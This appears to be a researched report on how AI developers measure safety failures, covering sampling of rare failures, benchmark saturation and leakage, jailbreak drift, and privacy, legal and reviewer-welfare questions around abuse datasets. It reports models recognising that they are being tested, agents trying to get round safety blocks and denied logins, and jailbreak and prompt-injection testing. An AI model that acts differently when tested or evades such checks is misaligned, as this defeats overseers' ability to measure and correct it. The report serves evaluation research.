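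If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent conversations include no instance of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3/p conversations, which is about 300,000 for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations and about 30 million for one that occurs once in ten million. The autograder must also detect the failure when it appears in the sample.

### Can models tell that they are in a simulation?

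A forecast would be misleading if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each was real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests, including coding problems and a mathematics exam.

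The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or people trying out what the model could do. The researchers also found a model's reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of the conventional tests.

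These results don't show that models recognise reported cases as tests, because the conventional tests in the comparison were mostly artificial and didn't include the challenging prompts. OpenAI says its tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. Reported cases are also real conversations, so they may not have it either, but the study didn't measure this.

The advantage is smaller for AI agents, whose work depends on files, websites and other tools that testers can't always reproduce. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. In the June study, a judge model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. When the simulator had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records,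 this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The newest results are less reassuring. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 against 73). The difference was similar when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, which suggests that awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

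One commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggested that tool errors, such as a file changing unexpectedly, make models suspect they are being tested. These errors also happen in real use, so models would still show some evaluation awareness in a perfectly realistic simulation.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Only the developer has recent production traffic. To test how well outsiders could forecast without it, Williams and colleagues replaced the private conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, the public log collected in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were then off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

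*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll call the forecasts "surprisingly accurate", and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a failure has become twice as common in a new model.

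GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at roughly its real rate, although the behavior didn't exist when people wrote those messages. Old conversations can therefore reveal new faults if those faults arise from ordinary requests. They are much less useful for failures involving tools and long tasks, where errors in the estimated rates were about 37 times as large as elsewhere. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

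Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the average error for dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard for a judge to identify without seeing what the model was unsure about.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models. This is odd, because Petri targets rare and serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Everyday behaviour may predict serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday faults.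 Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

Evaluators who have reported cases but no production traffic can use WildChat to check roughly whether the reports reflect the mix of failures in ordinary use. If harassment dominates the reports, but bad advice is far more common than harassment when the same model answers WildChat messages, the reports probably overstate harassment's share of failures. The actual failure rates would still be uncertain.

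### Why a poor guide to rates can be a good stress test

Production failures are so rare that comparing two models on ordinary traffic takes an enormous sample. GPT-5.2 gave bad replies about self-harm at a rate of 5.0 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4 at 3.7. The number of replies that each model must write for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

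n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For these rates, each model would have to write about four million replies. On the challenging prompts, the same models failed 4.7% and 1.3% of the time, and about 390 replies each would be enough. The small test can therefore show with far fewer replies that one model handles difficult conversations better, though it can't show how many people receive a bad reply.

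Hard cases also help engineers find problems to fix. After incidents with an AI model built to work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It reports that improving the model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI rebuilt other safeguards at the same time and published no figures with this claim, so it's unclear how much the tests contributed. The claim is still plausible, because a test can help engineers find the cause of a failure without measuring how often the failure occurs.

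A higher score on reported cases benefits users only if those cases represent a broader set of failures. If engineers teach a model to refuse the exact requests in an abuse dataset, its score will rise but almost nothing will change for users. Testing on a representative sample of ordinary use can detect this, because it would show no matching improvement.

### Typical failures or the worst ones?

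Some critics think developers have paid too much attention to hard prompts. thezvi cares little whether a determined user can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. thezvi therefore welcomed OpenAI's move towards forecasts for ordinary traffic. On this view, a low score on the Production Benchmarks' gore test is mainly a warning that the developer may have lost control of something. Williams and colleagues similarly write that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

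This argument is persuasive for individually small harms, such as most rudeness and bad homework help, because the total damage depends on how often they occur. It is less persuasive for a harm so serious that a developer wants to prevent even the first instance. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a service used by hundreds of millions of people would produce it regularly.

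Past traffic can also understate misuse, because attackers look for weaknesses and repeat the attacks that work. In WildChat, about 200 users sent the most common jailbreak a total of nearly 4,000 times. A representative sample taken before anyone discovers such a prompt won't contain it, so the estimated failure rate will be close to zero. Ordinary users in distress don't search for weaknesses this way, so the frequency of past failures is a better guide to the failures they will encounter.

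People who care about typical traffic can still consider a low failure rate too high. thezvi estimated from OpenAI's forecasts that Sol would get around restrictions in about one coding task in 400, in ways a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI called its rates of misaligned behaviour low, but thezvi thought this one was rather high, and probably an underestimate, since users don't always find out what the model did.

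### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Testers can concentrate on dangerous conversations and still estimate a failure rate, provided they know how likely they were to choose each one. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which testers take more conversations from the groups most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of a million conversations as risky. Testers replay all 2,000 and find 60 failures. They also replay a random 10,000 of the other 998,000 and find one failure, which represents about 100 in that group. They therefore estimate about 160 failures per million conversations, using 12,000 replays instead of a million.

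Most of that estimate comes from a single failed reply in the random group. The estimate would have been 60 if that group had contained no failures, and about 260 if it had contained two. A larger random group would make the estimate more stable but would take more work to check.

Rare replies to a single prompt pose the same problem. A model may answer the man's fourth request safely 9,999 times and write a threat on the next attempt, and testers who collect ten replies will almost certainly miss it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this with importance sampling. Testers collect replies from a second model that is more likely to cause harm, then give each harmful reply a weight:

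weight = chance that the tested model writes this reply / chance that the second model writes it

Suppose only one harmful reply is possible, and the second model writes it half the time while the tested model writes it once in 10,000 attempts. Testers sample replies from the second model and count each harmful one as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. About half of the samples are harmful, so the average is about 0.0001, which is the tested model's actual failure rate. In this simplified case, testers would need only a few dozen replies. Real models can phrase a threat in many ways, and the estimate will be poor if the second model rarely writes the kinds of threat that the tested model would.

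Reported cases also overrepresent dangerous conversations, but nobody set each conversation's chance of being included. The woman in the invented case complained because she received the threats and found the form. Another recipient might have blocked the sender and told nobody. Without knowing how many people do that, a developer can't work out how many threats the woman's complaint represents.

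## How long does an abuse dataset stay useful?

A set of reported cases can show which of two models handles hard conversations better, though not how common a failure is. Over time it stops being useful for that comparison. Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI dropped or replaced at least four safety tests, mostly because its newer models passed almost everything in them.

A model may score well on an old test because it handles abuse well, or because the developer trained it on the test's cases or copies of them leaked into the training data. The test may also be out of date, because abusers have moved on to methods it doesn't contain or the developer has rewritten the policy that made the original replies violations.

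### Retired tests

OpenAI's Standard set of requests for disallowed content stopped being informative in 2025. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent scored a perfect 1.000 in six of the set's eight categories, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI judged it equal to o3, an earlier model, on this set. On threatening harassment in the harder Production Benchmarks, the agent scored 0.803 and o3 scored 0.672. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the Standard set, and its December report on GPT-5.2 gave results only for the Production Benchmarks.

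An OpenAI jailbreak test also lost its usefulness in stages. OpenAI had adapted it from StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark, by inserting known jailbreaks into OpenAI's own harmful requests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Thinking scored between 0.995 and 0.999 in all four categories. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that, for GPT-5.2, the company removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, handled safely, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated". Before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI replaced the test with one in which attackers adapt over several turns.

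Removing the prompts that every model passes spreads the scores out without adding information. Suppose every model passes the same 900 of 1,000 prompts, and one model fails 20 of the other 100. It scores 98% on the full set and 80% on the filtered one, but the same 20 failures produce both scores. Filtering also removes prompts that could reveal a new model failing where all earlier models passed.

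The two tests that OpenAI dropped with GPT-6 Astra measured resistance to prompt injection. One, called "Connectors", hid instructions in material from connected services, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on it in July 2026. The other, "Search and Function-Calling", used stronger attacks, and Sol scored 0.910. By September, OpenAI considered both saturated. It now relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it introduced with GPT-5.6 two months earlier. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and 99.99% of its direct ones, and OpenAI already describes the direct test as saturated.

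Careful human work doesn't guarantee that an abuse dataset stays useful. For Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking of models, ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, and a reply counted as highly harmful only if three specialists agreed. Six of the eight models had between 8 and 20 such violations, with margins of error of 8 to 11, so the test could hardly rank them. Scale marked the ranking as deprecated as of January 2025. It doesn't give a reason there, but the overlapping scores would be a good reason.

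Some tests stop being useful while scores are still well below 100%. OpenAI thinks HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, is approaching a "noise ceiling". On one version of it, every model from GPT-5 to Astra has scored between 94% and 97%. Label errors can limit scores on an abuse dataset in a similar way.

### Training on the reported cases

An obvious way to start fixing a reported failure is to train the model on the reported conversation. But if the same conversation is also the test, passing it may not show that the failure is fixed. In the invented case, a model trained on the man's four requests might pass every time and still write threats to a landlord.

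Using separate material for training and testing avoids the worst of this. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used between 830 and 1,330 training examples for each model, built from HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests. It measured jailbreak success on two other collections and over-refusal on two more. Those collections could still provide a fair test of the trained models, which HarmBench no longer could.

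OpenAI's older prompt-injection tests lacked this separation. OpenAI acknowledges in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that these tests came from the same data as its training examples and so don't show how models handle new attacks. The table compares the function-calling test from that report with the stronger one OpenAI reported in July.

| Share of attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
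|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, from the same data as the training examples | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| Search and function-calling, with stronger attacks | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 |

GPT-5.1 looks like the safest of the three models on the first test but is clearly the weakest on the second, so anyone who relied on the first test alone would have chosen the wrong model. Training explains only part of the difference, because the newer test also covers search.

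Developers can detect this kind of inflation by holding out some material, which means never training on it. OpenAI held out the attacker model that wrote half of Astra's fixed jailbreak test, so the scores on the two halves can be compared. If a model resisted 99% of attacks from the familiar attacker and 81% from the held-out one, the combined score of 90% would hide the gap.

The split between training and test data has to keep similar cases together. WildChat contains thousands of copies of one popular jailbreak, and a random split would put some in each set. The variants of the man's conversation would likewise all have to go in the same set.

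Writing the test after training has ended gives a stronger guarantee that the model hasn't trained on it. OpenAI did this for a test in which a safety check blocks something an AI agent tried to do. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did. In a second test built after Astra's training, the agent ran into warnings such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way past them 64% of the time, and Astra did so 19% of the time. Astra can't have trained on either test, although it may have trained on similar situations.

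The factual errors that users flagged offer another check. A model that had only memorised corrections would repeat those errors less often but make about as many errors overall, which is roughly what GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra improved on both measures and made substantially fewer errors overall than Sol, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for its results.

### Leakage from public datasets

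Leakage happens when a developer accidentally trains a model on test cases, usually because someone published them and the developer later collected the page along with the rest of the web. The public files of JailbreakBench, a widely used jailbreak test, could leak this way. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that they contain 1,803 model replies to jailbreaks, of which 940 are marked as successful, in plain text that anyone can download.

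Prompts that leak into training data alongside refusals or labels will tend to raise a model's score. Leaked harmful replies could lower it by giving the model examples of compliance to imitate. A developer might also filter out such pages, in which case the leak would have no effect. Testers can't distinguish these possibilities from a score alone, so they compare results on published cases with results on new ones.

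*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's score fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while the filter with the smallest drop lost 6.5 points. Young suggests that the filters' training data had included public prompts.

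However, the two sets also differ in other ways. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A filter that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points without any leakage. This can't account for all of Qwen3Guard's drop in score. Even if it classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones, and it caught at most 36% of the harmful new ones. But Young wrote many of the new prompts to sound like business or research requests, which may make them harder to spot. A fairer test would be to reword the public prompts while keeping their meaning and difficulty, and see whether the score dropped.

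The usual way to keep a test useful is to keep it secret. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, divides its main safety test into a public practice set and a private official one. It also withholds the attacks used in its jailbreak test, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied eleven of these attacks to 264 harmful requests. Across eight models, 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% when the attacks were applied.

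Three of the larger models behaved more safely under attack than without it. They may have learned to recognise the form of a known jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains, though Maple and colleagues also mention grading errors and genuine robustness as possible causes. Secrecy gives limited protection against this kind of learning, because the attacks came from published work and community submissions that developers can read too. Testers can check whether a model is reacting to the form by putting a harmless request inside the same jailbreak and seeing whether the model refuses that as well. A model that does would score well on old jailbreaks but might fail on any that look different.

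### When abusers change their methods

A fixed test doesn't include new methods of attack, so its score may stay the same while real protection gets worse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline using about 3,900 dated jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Repeated tests on the first month's jailbreaks would not have shown this increase.

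Retraining solved most of the problem. With the detector set to flag one harmless message in a thousand, the fixed version caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period. A version retrained every week caught 99.7%, whether the new labels came from people or from the detector's own classifications. The detector could do without further human labels only because people had already labelled a month of messages. When they had labelled just one week, the self-labelling version caught 97.3% at a setting that allowed more false alarms, compared with 99.8% for a version that kept receiving human labels.

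Self-labelling also depends on attacks changing slowly. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data, and the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It ignores the wording of a suspicious prompt and tests whether the prompt gets a model to answer other harmful requests. It was less accurate on familiar attacks, so the researchers suggest using it to find new ones for people to examine.

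These figures probably don't give the true speed of change. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated uses of 76 templates from a website where people voted on which ones worked. Piet and colleagues inferred each template's popularity from the votes and dated its arrival to the day its votes peaked. They attached a random harmful request to most of the jailbreaks. The study also covers only single messages, from a year when chatbots were new and many users were sharing jailbreaks. People in distress have no reason to change their wording to get past a filter, so cases about self-harm may stay useful longer than jailbreaks.

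A developer can look for this kind of ageing by checking whether a growing share of newly verified cases resemble nothing in the dataset. The detector's confidence about jailbreaks also fell gradually in the 2023 study, and such a decline could serve as an early warning.

### When the policy changes

A verified case records a breach of the policy in force at the time. If the developer later relaxes the policy, a test based on that case may fail replies that are now acceptable. If the developer tightens the policy, the test may pass replies that now break it. OpenAI's shift from refusals to safe completions could have caused the first problem, because a safe partial answer would fail a case marked "must refuse".

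OpenAI's published scores show how much a change in measurement can affect a model's score. Each row below gives one model's scores in one category from two successive safety reports.

| Model and category | Earlier report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, help with non-violent crime | 0.837 (March 2026) | 0.990 (April 2026) |
| GPT-5.2, help with non-violent crime | 0.923 (March) | 0.993 (April) |
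| GPT-5.1, prompt injection through connectors | 0.781 (March) | 0.649 (April) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt injection through connectors | 0.963 (April) | 1.000 (July) |
| GPT-5.5, simulated mental health conversations | 0.981 (April) | 0.820 (July) |

In March, OpenAI described GPT-5.4's perfect score on non-violent crime as a statistically significant improvement on GPT-5.2's 0.923. A month later, GPT-5.2 scored 0.993, which removed most of the improvement.

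In its July report, OpenAI advises readers not to compare its latest results with scores outside the same table. OpenAI renamed the "violence" test "gore" without changing it, but merged "hate" with "harassment", which ended both earlier series of scores. Outsiders can't tell whether a new policy, a new autograder or an updated model changed a given score.

A developer can separate the causes by scoring the old model under both sets of rules:

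reported change = (new model, new rules − old model, new rules) + (old model, new rules − old model, old rules)

When two models are scored at different times, the gap between their scores combines the difference between the models with any change in measurement. GPT-5.5 scored 0.993 on non-violent crime in April, 7 percentage points above GPT-5.2's score in March. But GPT-5.2 also scored 0.993 in April, so the whole gain came from the change in measurement. If the developer has saved the old model's replies, it can grade those same replies again and rule out any change in the model.

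The cases also need rechecking. Pinterest, for example, relabels its whole reference set after a policy change. Reviewers can start with the cases a policy change is most likely to affect. In a scheduled review, they might have found the acceptable translation requests in OpenAI's hate test before those requests affected GPT-5.5's published score.

### Dated batches and new cases

If every case in a dataset has a date, testers can detect several of these problems at once. Suppose a new model passes 98% of the cases reported in January and 85% of those reported in June, after its training ended. The June cases may just be harder, so the testers also run an older model that trained on neither batch. If the older model passes 80% of both, the batches are about equally hard for it. The new model's advantage is 18 points on the January cases but only 5 on the June cases, which suggests that most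 of its progress was specific to cases it had seen or to methods people no longer use.

OpenAI's outside test of prompt injection uses 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in the first and second quarters of 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol, so the test still separates models that score close to 100% on OpenAI's own attacks. But OpenAI combines the two quarters when it reports these rates, so readers can't tell whether the later attacks worked better.

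The dataset needs a steady supply of new cases, and small batches give imprecise results. A developer that verifies 100 cases a month and holds out a quarter of them gets 25 new test cases a month. A 90% pass rate on those 25 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Combining three months of cases would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but the developer would notice changes later.

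Held-out cases also become less useful for testing as developers use them. Once engineers have read the failures in a batch and adjusted the model to fix them, the batch is in effect training material, even if none of its conversations entered the training data. The developer can then use that batch for training and hold out a newer one.

Other developers revise their tests as well. Anthropic added harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 it updated its long-conversation tests to match new threats. Such revisions keep the tests relevant, but new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the developer also runs older models on the new version.

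### What old cases are still good for

A test on which every model scores 100% can't show improvement, but it can still show a decline. For example, GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on the filtered StrongREJECT test. OpenAI blamed some of the errors on its autograder, but the rest seemed to reflect a real decline in handling requests for illegal activity. Regression tests are meant to catch such declines, so the man's case belongs in one for as long as the developer's policy forbids threats, even if every new model passes it.

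Training a model on a reported case does little harm when testers use the case only to check whether that failure has come back, because the developer wants the repair to hold on exactly that conversation. A pass is very weak evidence of how the model handles similar requests, so testers should keep these results separate from any score they use to compare models.

A large collection of old cases will produce false alarms. If a developer reruns 2,000 cases and a sound model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each one, the chance of at least one failure is 86%. Engineers should therefore rerun a failed case many times before deciding that the problem has returned.

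Test results can also be falsely reassuring if the setup has changed. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines the effect of the current date in the system prompt, which testers rarely record. The researchers collected 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on a small open model when the system prompt gave the date as 26 April 2026. Of these, 472 also worked on a larger model. With other plausible dates, between 84% and 90% of the 472 still worked.

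A developer that reran these jailbreaks on a later day could conclude that it had fixed more than a tenth of them, even though the model had not changed. Part of the drop may occur because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked with one particular date in the system prompt. Refusals of harmless prompts, which they had not selected this way, did not change significantly. Testers can avoid the problem by saving each case's original system prompt, including the date, and using it in every rerun.

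## Who may keep, share and test with real abuse records?

Engineers can rerun the man's case for years only if they keep his conversation that long. He may have given the developer permission to use it, but his former partner, whose name and old messages appear throughout, did not. Many of the details that make the transcript a realistic test would also hurt her if it leaked.

### What users agree to

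OpenAI's replay studies depend on a ChatGPT setting that lets the company use a person's conversations to improve its models. The setting covers everything the person types until they change it, whereas people who use Claude's feedback button choose to send Anthropic a single conversation. Before a study, OpenAI uses software to remove account identifiers and personal details, and it publishes only aggregate results.

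Some ChatGPT users may never have looked at that setting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group that renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm in 2026, set up a test account in Ireland. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the testers kept all the default settings except "Improve model for everyone", which they had to turn off. Users can therefore "allow" the use of their data by leaving that setting unchanged.

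People who turn off data sharing may talk to ChatGPT about different things than other users do. Suppose a quarter of users have turned it off, and bad replies occur in 80 of every 100,000 of their conversations, compared with 40 for other users. If both groups use ChatGPT equally, the overall rate is 50 per 100,000, but a study limited to people who share their data would find 40. OpenAI can't measure the difference directly without using the conversations that these people withheld.

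Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18, so its feedback should contain few conversations with minors, apart from those who lied about their age. Researchers will therefore also learn little about how Claude treats a 13-year-old from a test built on that feedback.

A user's permission also doesn't count as permission from the people he writes about. In the invented case, the woman can let the developer use the messages she received, but the transcript contains much more about her, and she has never seen it. If only the man's permission counted, he could keep his own threats out of the dataset by changing a setting. Her complaint gives the developer a good reason to read the conversation and stop him. Keeping it afterwards as a test is a separate use, and the developer should ask her about it because a leak would hurt her most.

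### Removing names

De-identification is supposed to make this less of a problem, but it fails most often on conversations with many identifying details, which need it most. Conversations about stalking and harassment tend to be full of names, streets, workplaces and dates. If the software misses one identifying detail in a hundred, independently each time, it will remove every detail from a conversation with five of them 95% of the time (0.99⁵), but from a conversation with thirty only 74% of the time.

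Even with every name removed, anyone who knows the couple could recognise them from how they met and what he accuses her of. A reviewer could change those facts too, but each change makes the case less like the conversation that produced the failure.

The software can also distort the results. OpenAI suspects this happened when GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate more facts than its predecessor. If the software replaced "Marie Curie" with "Anna Smith" in a homework question, a model that recognized Curie from the context and mentioned her Nobel Prizes would appear to have invented them. A more capable model is more likely to recognize her, so it could look less honest than the older one. OpenAI said it would investigate whether the software had affected the two models differently.

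A developer could measure how de-identification software affects a model's failure rate by having the same model answer each conversation before and after de-identification. Any consistent difference would come from the software. But someone would have to process the original conversations, so the check reduces the privacy that de-identification is meant to provide.

### When the company changes hands

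Conversations collected by one company may end up with another. Character.AI is an app on which people talk with invented characters. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale.

Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that a Justice Department office had asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it seemed to allow the sale of at least some users' chats. It also quoted the chatbot telling a user that it would share nothing without "explicit permission". The app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

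Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The platform holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts. North Carolina's attorney general said in a statement that the court had ordered an ombudsman's review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

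On 2 December the company named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling data to "a data buyer". It says the buyer will keep the app running and chat histories will move with the app so users don't lose them. The sale still needs the court's approval. Hearings are due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

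The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. This protects the children whom the company has identified, but the transfer could still include data from a child who registered as an adult. Parents and lawmakers have alleged that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged sexual conversations and talk of self-harm with minors. Because the buyer won't have those conversations, it can't replay them to check whether its models would do the same.

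A developer that expects to keep abuse cases for a long time can prepare for a sale by storing a small number of verified, de-identified cases separately from its ordinary chat records, under terms that restrict their use to safety testing. A bankruptcy court might still change those terms, but there would be less data to sell.

### Material that is illegal to hold

Reviewers normally confirm a report by looking at the reported content, and engineers confirm it by reproducing that content. Both can be crimes when the content is child sexual abuse images. In the UK, it is illegal to make, possess or distribute such images, even if they are AI-generated. A tester who asks an image model for one, expecting a refusal, will have made an illegal image if the model complies.

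The British government proposed a way round this in November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) introduced a "technology testing defence" for people who test AI models. It was to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent as well as child sexual abuse material. Ministers told the House of Lords that testers would need authorisation and work under strict conditions, and that breaking those conditions could be an offence (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

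The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The Home Office's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit "relevant organisations" to possess image generators built for child sexual abuse, for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. The Act therefore doesn't authorise any tester by itself. Until regulations cover an organisation, it runs the same legal risk as before.

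The same Act makes it a crime to possess, adapt or supply such a generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence isn't aimed at ordinary AI developers whose models offenders misuse. Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, expected the Act to take effect on 29 June, but in late July the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) was still labelled "Prospective", meaning the offence was not yet in force in England and Wales.

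Written records can be illegal too. Since 2015, British law has made it an offence to possess any item "that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". A saved transcript in which a chatbot gave such advice could fit that description. The law has a defence for people with a legitimate reason to hold the item. A developer's safety team could probably prove this more easily than a hobbyist who had downloaded a million chat logs to study jailbreaks.

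Under the US REPORT Act of 2024, online services that report child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse must preserve it for a year and may keep it longer to help reduce exploitation. The Act does not cover testing, and it gives outside researchers no permission to hold the material or to try to make a model produce it.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on developers for most of the evidence on this subject. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks include a category for sexual content involving minors, in which GPT-5.4 scored 0.966 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.941. A university researcher who wanted to check those scores with similar cases would need legal advice before collecting any.

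Outsiders can at least screen the records they already have. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material and guidance for other developers, both of which OpenAI released in November 2026. Running a detector over a collection before anyone opens it should make reviewers less likely to come across such material unprepared, though detectors miss some of it.

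### The people who read the reports

Reading abusive text for work can make people ill. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* on Kenyan workers who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a passage about sexual abuse. Their employer, Sama, offered counselling, but they said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because managers wanted them to work faster.

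The medical evidence is stronger for people who moderate social media. Ian Kanyanya, a Kenyan psychiatrist, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to court filings that became public in December 2024. These moderators were suing Meta and the contractor that employed them, so they don't represent moderators in general, and they had watched videos as well as read text. Their diagnoses don't show how common the disorder is among people who review chatbot conversations, but together with Perrigo's interviews they make the risk hard to dismiss.

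More careful verification increases this exposure. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 reports were true. If one reviewer reads each report, the staff read real abuse 500 times. If at least two of three reviewers must confirm a case, two people read every report and a third reads those on which they disagree, so the staff read real abuse about 1,090 times. If a second reviewer reads only the reports the first confirmed, that number falls only slightly, to about 950.

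Developers can reduce the strain on reviewers by having a model sort reports first, so that nobody has to read many nearly identical jailbreaks to confirm one. They can also limit the hours anyone spends on the worst subjects, warn reviewers what a transcript contains, and pay for individual counselling during working time. Ganguli and colleagues let the crowd workers who attacked Anthropic's models choose topics they could tolerate. This is harder to arrange for reviewers, because somebody has to read the reports about suicide, but a team with enough people can still let individual members decline them.

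Models can't take over all of this work. In ChatGPT's system for warning parents about a teenager at risk, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert. The reviewers have to quickly read conversations with children in crisis.

### Who gets to see the dataset?

A published abuse dataset can teach people how to abuse a model, but some records are much more dangerous than others. A transcript in which a chatbot flatters a lonely man gives an attacker nothing to copy. Attackers can reuse a jailbreak that still works, and the record of any successful jailbreak may also contain the harmful answer. The organiser can publish records like the flattery transcript and withhold the jailbreaks, or publish a jailbreak's subject and verdict without its wording.

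| Access | Example | What outsiders can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | JailbreakBench's public files | Prompts, replies and labels | Abusers copy what works, and developers may train on it by accident |
| Users accept conditions first | *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | The conversations and their automatic labels | Somebody leaks a copy, and nobody can recall it |
| An organiser runs the test | MLCommons' official set | Scores, and a separate practice set | Label errors may stay hidden |
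| The developer keeps it | OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | Whatever scores the developer publishes | Label errors may stay hidden, and the developer chooses what to report |

Gated access means that people must apply or accept conditions before they can get the data. People who download *LMSYS-Chat-1M* must agree not to try to identify its users or pass the data on, and to delete their copies if the operators ask. Such terms make careless sharing less likely and give the operators grounds to act against someone who breaks them, but they don't stop a person who lies about why they want the data.

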